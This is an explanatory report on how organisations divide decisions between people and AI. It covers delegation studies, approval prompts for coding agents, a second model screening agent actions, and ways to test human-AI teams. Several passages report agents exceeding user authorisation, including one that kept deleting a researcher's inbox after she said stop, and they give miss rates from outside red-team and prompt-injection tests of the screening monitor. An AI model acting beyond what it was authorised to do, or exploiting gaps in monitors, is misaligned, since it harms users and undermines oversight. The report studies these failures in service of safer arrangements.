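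Handing questions over helped much less in a test with a newer model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions that ranged from expert knowledge to spotting deception. The AI alone answered 68.9% correctly, and sending its low-confidence questions to people raised this to only 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, but the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was not a useful guide to which questions to hand over. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, the AI gained ten of a possible 12.9 points.

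The power to hand cases over should therefore go to whoever can tell when they are likely to be wrong. The insurer can use past claims to check this for both the AI and the handlers. For example, the AI's handovers are useful if its error rate is much higher on the claims it would pass to a handler than on those it would keep.

An AI that delegates also controls which cases people see. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, cites an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated to them, whether or not they knew it was delegating. But if the AI confidently settled a claim the wrong way, handlers would never see it, however satisfied they were. Giving them the right to call in any claim would return some control to them, though they would need a reason to look.

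People can delegate cases only on the basis of what they can see. A handler may know that a claim concerns subsidence but not which subsidence claims are unusual, so she delegates all of them or none. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) shows mathematically that the best AI for such a person can produce far better joint results than the AI that is most accurate alone. If handlers delegate only storm claims, for example, the insurer would do better with an AI that is good at storm claims, even if it is poor at subsidence.

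### Delegating unseen and adopting an answer

Fügener's participants handed a photograph to the AI without seeing its answer. Reading a recommendation and then following it is a different choice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded the same people making both kinds of choice. Over 24 quiz matches, 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents that outside developers had built for the event.

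On the first type of question, a moderator read out clues that gradually became easier. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer, which counted immediately. If it was wrong, the team lost five points and could no longer answer that question. Before any question, teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. The researchers analysed 387 of these delegation decisions.

On the second type, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 adoption decisions.

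The two choices correspond to the two settings an organisation has to decide. An AI that isn't muted holds a decision right, because its answer takes effect before anyone checks it. On the second type of question, the AI only advises, and it continued to do so when muted, so a team could withdraw the decision right and keep the recommendations. One team muted an AI that had interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Its knowledge might still be useful on questions where the players could check it first.

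Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout, and that teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. Compared with that ideal, teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, and the early decisions came almost ten questions too soon in a game of 20. Because muting was permanent, a team that muted an AI after one bad answer also lost all the good answers that would have followed.

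The insurer could avoid that loss by making such withdrawals temporary and limiting them to one type of claim. If the AI wrongly pays two storm claims in a week, a handler might suspend its right to pay storm claims until someone has reviewed the two payments. The AI would still pay burst-pipe claims and advise on both types of claim.

Teams were good at judging which AI answers to adopt. Their own first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, better than the 77.6% they would have achieved by always picking the better of the two AI answers. In the published version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and were misled by a wrong one 1.5% of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the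 team failed to adopt a correct alternative 60.7% of the time.

When people can see an AI's answer, they can check it. For one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The other answered "nitrogen" with 87%. The players had already said nitrogen and kept their answer despite the higher score for carbon. When people and AIs disagreed, confidence scores were little better than chance at showing who was right.

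Recognising a good answer is often easier than predicting whether the AI will produce one. An insurer therefore can't assume that handlers who judge recommendations well also know which claims to hand over unread. The quiz doesn't measure the size of that difference, because the two types of question had different rules. The question writers also targeted known weaknesses of AI systems, and the agents used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

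### Giving the AI's recommendation a weight

Each handover so far gives the whole decision to one party. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, a paper from June 2026, proposes sharing it. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a reference process that it has already validated:

final decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

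The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. Suppose a pension fund's AI recommends holding 60% of the fund's money in shares and its established model recommends 40%. With α at 0.25, the fund holds 45%. If the AI's record improves and α rises to 0.5, the fund holds 50%.

The organisation updates α as evidence arrives, based on the AI's past reliability, the uncertainty about current conditions and the consequences of a mistake. It records the AI's stated confidence separately and does not treat it as proof of reliability, so an AI cannot gain influence merely by reporting greater certainty.

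Dixon tested the method on simulated data and past market data. In the simulations, it scored higher than five simpler rules when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that moved straight back towards the reference process did better. The scores measure the same objective that the method tries to maximise, which gives it an advantage over rules designed for other purposes.

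α measures the AI's influence on the result, though Dixon describes it as delegated authority. The person who sets α and can change it holds the decision right. That person should also answer for the 45% holding, which neither the AI nor the established model recommended.

Blending works for share holdings because a value between the two recommendations is a sensible choice, but many decisions have no sensible middle. If the AI recommends paying £800 for the storm-damaged fence and the reference process recommends paying nothing because the policy excludes it, an equal blend pays £400, which is wrong by £400 whether or not the policy covers the fence. Some recommendations can't be blended at all, such as conflicting advice to a surgeon about which knee to operate on.

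The insurer could use α as the probability of following the AI, but two customers with identical claims might then get different results by chance. It would be better to blend the estimates behind the recommendations. If the AI gives the fence an 80% chance of being covered and the reference process gives it 30%, a weight of 0.25 on the AI's estimate produces 42.5%, and a weight of 0.5 produces 55%. The insurer can then use the combined figure to decide whether to pay or refuse the claim.

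## Approving the actions of AI agents

The handovers described so far concern whole decisions, such as those about a claim or a photograph. An AI agent working on a task takes dozens or hundreds of smaller actions, and some of them, such as deleting a folder, can do damage that isn't visible in the finished work. Organisations usually guard against this with an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it.

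Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. During 2026 Anthropic moved Claude Code from asking users about each action to having a second AI model screen most of the risky ones, and published figures to justify the change.

### Five ways to control an agent's actions

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent decides it needs to install a package. The program that runs the agent receives the install command, shows it to the developer and waits for her answer. If she allows it, the command runs and the agent reads the result. If she refuses, the agent has to try something else. She therefore holds the decision right over that action, and the agent only proposes it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents' technical and safety features,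 records that Claude Code needed permission to edit files, run commands or read anything outside its starting folder.

Asking every time is one of five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What settles each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The person's answer | People stop reading the prompts. |
| Remember permissions | A rule the person set earlier, such as "always allow the test command" | The rule also covers later cases she didn't think of. |
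| Restricted environment, or "sandbox" | The agent's choice, within limits that the software enforces | Work that needs the internet or other files fails until someone changes the limits. |
| Screening by a second model | The second model's judgement | The second model sometimes misjudges an action. |
| Ask nothing | The agent's choice | Nothing stops a mistake. |

An organisation can combine these methods or choose a different one for each type of action, as in the phishing table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen used approval prompts, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write policies. The paper counted no system that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. Claude Code's screening, available as a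 preview since March, comes close to that description, so the count may already have been out of date.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These high rates alone are weak evidence that users approved without thinking, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work. This suggests they could be critical, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

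The users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Requiring approval for everything by default had therefore led many people to turn the prompts off entirely.

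*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code may not reveal that a command read a password file or deleted data, because neither action has to leave a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey doesn't show why, but this result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make people read approval prompts.

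### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval (no prompts) in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In the study, people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops.

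The agent also paused on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its pauses and asked for approval before acting in 11%.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each of an agent's actions to monitoring its work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises against laws requiring a person to approve every action, which it expects would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people let it work for longer.

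The same figures support a less favourable reading. If people interrupt at a constant rate per minute, they will interrupt nearly twice as many turns when turns last twice as long, even if they watch no more closely. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the extra interruptions may also be refusals that users would previously have made at an approval prompt. Many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns ran uninterrupted, and the study doesn't show how many harmful actions people caught in the other 9%.

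The agent's own pauses are also an incomplete safeguard, because an agent asks when it recognises that it is unsure. If it is confident that the user wants a folder deleted, it has no reason to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may pause at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions.

Anthropic also warns that the pattern may not carry over to other work. Developers can test code before releasing it, but checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it. An insurer that let claims handlers switch off approval prompts as they gained experience would need its own evidence that they still noticed mistakes.

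### From asking to screening

Anthropic launched the screening, which it calls auto mode, on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's own *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview for one of the company's business plans. Claude Code then still asked by default before every file change and command. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Sessions launched by other software or using a configuration for US health data still started with manual approval.

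In auto mode, the agent may read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and developers can usually reverse an edit. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a second model for approval. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something.

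The second model works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about the actions the first flagged. Anthropic measured the effect of each pass using 10,000 of its employees' real actions and 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions allowed |
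|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from 85 to 4 in every 1,000, but the system also misses more of the actions it should stop. Because the estimate rests on only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a developer who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The harder part of screening is therefore judging how much authority an instruction grants. A human reviewer has an advantage here if she gave the instruction and is paying attention.

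When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The second model therefore decides whether most risky actions go ahead, but the user has higher authority because she can change modes or run the command herself.

At launch, Anthropic said switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic bases its case for making auto mode the default on how people typically respond to approval prompts.

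### The test with 1,053 people

The main evidence for that case is an experiment reported in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

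Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
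| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If these people had checked everything that auto mode allowed, they would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because they mostly missed the same commands that its screening model missed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Repeated prompts may have worn people down, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

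People and auto mode faced the same commands, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap between them, and the gap is far too large to be chance. The experiment shows that people who click through prompts on an unfamiliar project miss most of the plainly dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about developers working on their own systems, because the testers had none of their own files at stake. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

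The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a model that blocked everything would score 100%. The 0.4% rate of blocking harmless actions therefore matters, but Anthropic measured it separately and on its own staff. Anthropic was testing its own product throughout, although the vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers.

A lower miss rate also doesn't guarantee less total harm. People let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did (910 against 116). If agents working without prompts attempted more than eight times as many dangerous actions, more would get through in total, even though auto mode caught a larger share. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. It may not take nine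 times as many actions, or nine times as many dangerous ones, but the longer runs are a reason to measure total harm as well as the miss rate.

### Data from real sessions

Anthropic looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model rated each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

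These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often sessions in each mode get flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The data is consistent with auto mode being safer but can't show that it is.

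### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic brought in two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks for two weeks, and Anthropic strengthened the screening in response. The share of all the attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic had already seen some of them. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

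Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains hidden instructions. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was only 0.09% even with Claude Code's permission checks off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Screening appeared to matter more for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where attacks on the GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review system.

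Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring the Permission Gate* as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk was not. These requests therefore test the kind of judgement behind most of the misses that Anthropic found. According to a later paper on permission rules, the evaluation showed that automated permission systems missed some of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

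In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic screening is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also set rules in advance for the kinds of action they care about. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

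The first group had to approve each action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Own rules |
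|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. Their protection was statistically significantly weaker than the first group's, but the difference from the second group was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time overall, because setting the rules also took time.

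Most of the rules postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they usually said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to pay attention.

It is unclear why these participants approved more often. Some of the people most likely to refuse had already chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected, but the experiment didn't test that.

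In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Any screening model that refers doubtful actions to a person instead of blocking them therefore depends on that person's attention. Claude Code's model avoids this in most cases by blocking the action on its own.

Yan judged the actions against the assigned tasks, which may differ from what participants wanted. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have wanted the call. The simulation also used no real money or messages.

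### Prompts that show what an action would complete

An action can look harmless on its own but break a rule because of what came before it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a file called "report.csv" and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

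*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts for such cases. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each prompt, each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
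| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last prompt would state that the agent built the attachment from individual invoices and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user would then judge whether that breaks her instruction.

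Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further improvement from stating the combined effect was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People decided about five seconds faster with the combined effect stated than with the log, which was the clearer benefit.

Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and in this study half the requests were unsafe. In ordinary work, where almost every request is safe, people would probably be less alert. The fuller prompt also takes twice as long as the short description. At 50 prompts a day, that adds about 14 minutes, so it suits a few important actions better than every command.

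The researchers also tested the software that traces where each file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software could block actions directly, the rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

Another approach is to find out what a command does before approving it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files it changes and what it tries to send, and has a model compare those effects with the user's request. The system keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. Checking the effects helps because the same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on how each project is set up.

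On one set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this system, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing ones. On tasks where the wording of the command gave no sign of the harm, 7.8% ended in harm with this system and 35.3% to 94.1% with the other six. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but an OpenAI model did the screening, so the comparison doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. The new system can't undo anything that leaves the copy, such as a sent email, so it cuts off the internet while the command runs.

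### Permitted but not intended

An agent can also stay within every permission and still do something the user didn't want. Suppose a developer lets an agent edit any file in a project and asks it to fix the login page. If the agent also rewrites the payment system, it has broken no access rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They found that people decide on permissions based partly on an action's risk, its scope and whether it fits the task. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

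They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A developer who has allowed the same command ten times may just be tired, and software that offers to stop asking could lead her to approve it permanently for that reason. A refusal can be ambiguous too. If she refuses to let the agent delete a database table, she may object to that one command or to rebuilding the database at all. An agent that assumes the first will look for another way to do the same thing. A prompt could let her choose between "not this action" and "not this approach".

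These findings describe what practitioners report, and the study didn't test whether the proposed changes would improve their decisions. The findings are consistent with the survey of 203 developers, who said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for.

### Enforced limits and written instructions

Developers often try to limit an agent's actions with written instructions, but these only influence what the agent tries to do. For example, CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions for Claude Code, might include "never run this command", and the model could still try to run it. Claude Code also has permission rules, which the program enforces. If a rule denies the command, the program refuses to run it even if the model tries.

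*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) identified 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and measured how many could be enforced by a control built into Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% had a matching control, depending on how closely it had to fit the rule. For example, a permission rule can block a named command that displays passwords, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the software would have to recognise a secret in the text. A developer could add a separate scanner for that, but she would not learn from the file that she needs one.

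The difference matters most when the agent misjudges its task. In a case described in Yan's paper on permission rules, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

A screening model falls between an instruction and a fixed rule. It can stop an action the agent has chosen, but it relies on judgement and will sometimes be wrong. Fixed rules are predictable but don't account for whether a deletion fits the task. The customers in Vorwerck's article combine the two. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use auto mode but deny the most dangerous commands outright. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live systems.

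The company with the phishing agent needs a fixed rule for permanent deletion, which requires an analyst's approval under the company's table. The company can avoid relying on the agent to follow an instruction like "never delete mail without approval" by giving it an account that can't delete mail.

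## Testing whether the arrangement works

When an organisation sets decision rights and limits on what the AI may recommend, it is predicting how well people and AI will work together. To test this, it has to compare the arrangement with the person alone and the AI alone on the same kind of cases. It also has to vary the decision rights and the recommendation limits separately, or it won't know which of them produced the result.

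### A test the insurer could run

The home insurer wants to let its AI pay claims under £500 but bar it from recommending refusal. It could test this arrangement by randomly assigning past claims to handlers working under different rules, using claims for which a panel of senior handlers has agreed the right outcome. The table gives invented figures for the number of claims settled correctly out of 1,000.

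| | AI free to recommend anything | AI may never recommend refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A handler decides every claim | 860 | 880 |
| The AI may pay claims under £500 | 900 | 905 |

Handlers working without AI settle 840 correctly, and the AI deciding everything settles 910.

The recommendation limit adds 20 correct settlements when handlers decide every claim, but only 5 when the AI pays the small ones. Letting the AI pay small claims adds 40 without the limit and 25 with it. An insurer that changed both settings at once would see only the total gain of 45, and might credit the limit with an improvement that came mostly from letting the AI pay small claims. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also tested each combination of the two settings.

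The proposed arrangement beats handlers alone by 65 claims. The AI alone beats the arrangement by five in 1,000, but that gap could easily be due to chance, and the insurer may have good reasons to keep handlers anyway. Even the 20-claim effect of the limit could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the insurer would need roughly 4,400 claims in each version.

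### Why the test needs the AI alone

Many evaluations compare people who use AI with people who don't, but leave out the AI by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The effects below are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means a difference of half the typical spread in performance.

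| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, on tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, on tasks of creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger than people | −0.54 |

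So AI usually helped people, but on average the organisation would have done better using only the stronger of the two. One experiment from the review, which gave people an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks, clearly shows the reversal in the last two rows.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

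Without the middle column, the work on hotel reviews would appear to show a 14-point gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

The result concerns earlier systems. In over 95% of the cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the review provides little evidence about selective automation. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, also points out that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

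Newer evidence shows the same pattern for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced that loss to 0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, which is needed to judge whether the combination was worth having. Arrangements that divided the work between person and AI tended to do better, but the researchers treat this as something to test in future experiments. They checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors in the data may remain.

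Tests may make people look worse than they would be after some practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the earlier review told participants the right answers during the task. Where the AI explained its advice, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone if people also got this feedback (+0.30), and worse if they didn't (−0.31). The +0.30 could still be due to chance, and no study assigned feedback at random. The insurer should give its handlers the same feedback in the test as they will get in the job. If they learn the right answer after every test claim but never in ordinary work, the test will probably make the arrangement look better than it is.

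### Testing on live cases

Handlers may take more care with a test claim than with the fortieth claim of the day, so the insurer also needs evidence from real work. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that works even where the law requires a person to decide. The organisation randomly chooses, for each case, whether that person sees the AI's recommendation.

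One experiment covered about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either released people on a signature or required them to deposit cash. The judge saw a risk-scoring tool's recommendation in about half of the hearings, chosen at random.

Nobody learns how a person held for cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature, so a judge's mistakes can't all be counted. But randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the tool makes it possible to estimate the difference in mistakes. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people. Without the tool, the judge releases 700 on a signature, and 100 of them reoffend. With it, the judge releases 720, and 90 reoffend. That is ten fewer mistaken releases. The number of people who were released and behaved well also rises from 600 to 630. Because the groups are alike on average, the judge must have demanded cash unnecessarily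 from 30 fewer people. The tool has therefore prevented 40 mistakes, although the total number in each group remains unknown.

In the actual trial, the tool changed some decisions but did not improve them. The judge agreed with its recommendation in about 70% of hearings without seeing it and 75% after seeing it, and the error rate stayed the same. The researchers could only estimate a range for how well the tool would have done alone, because it would have released some people whom the judge did not, but it did worse than the judge on two of the three outcomes they studied. Dyevre's wider review of AI in criminal courts (*Man and machine*, 2026) also finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

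### What an override rate leaves out

Managers often count overrides because they can get the number from a log without knowing the right answers. Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and two reviewers each override it 60 times.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| AI errors corrected | 40 | 10 |
| Right answers spoiled | 20 | 50 |
| Final decisions that are right | 920 | 860 |

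A and B both override the AI in 6% of cases, but A gets more answers right than the AI and B gets fewer. When the answer is yes or no, overrides help only if more than half of them are right, however many there are. When a handler chooses between several amounts, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of right answers unchanged.

Pairs like this occur in real data. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts of right and wrong answers from seven clinical studies. Two of the studies come from one large project with European clinicians. In both, doctors answered first, saw the output of a simulated AI and then gave a final answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

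| | Judging potential for bleeding | Judging activity of ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that differed from the AI's | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| AI errors corrected | 414 | 546 |
| Right AI answers spoiled | 702 | 360 |
| Doctors alone | 73.0% | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Doctors with AI | 77.9% | 84.2% |

In two of the seven studies, the doctors departed from the AI's advice about equally often, but they scored more than five points below the AI in one and four points above it in the other. Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven.

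Individual judges can differ in how well they override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large US city. It estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. The two groups overrode it at similar rates and for similar defendants, but the better judges seemed to make good use of information the algorithm lacked. In Dane County, the tool did worse than human judgment, so a court can't assume that another court's results apply to its own.

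### Other measures and how they mislead

Measuring reliance separately for the AI's right and wrong answers is more useful than measuring the override rate. Reviewer A accepted 60 of the AI's 100 errors and rejected 2% of its right answers. Reviewer B accepted 90 of the errors and rejected nearly 6% of the right answers. An overall agreement rate would combine each reviewer's two results into one figure. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports that an audit found Spanish police accepted 95% of the risk ratings from a system for domestic abuse cases, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the accepted ratings were right.

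Even the split figures don't show what caused an error. If A would have made the same 60 mistakes without the AI, she wasn't relying on it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Among these, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that they didn't switch to. The insurer can collect first answers on a sample of claims, but a handler who has to answer before seeing the advice may read the file more carefully than usual.

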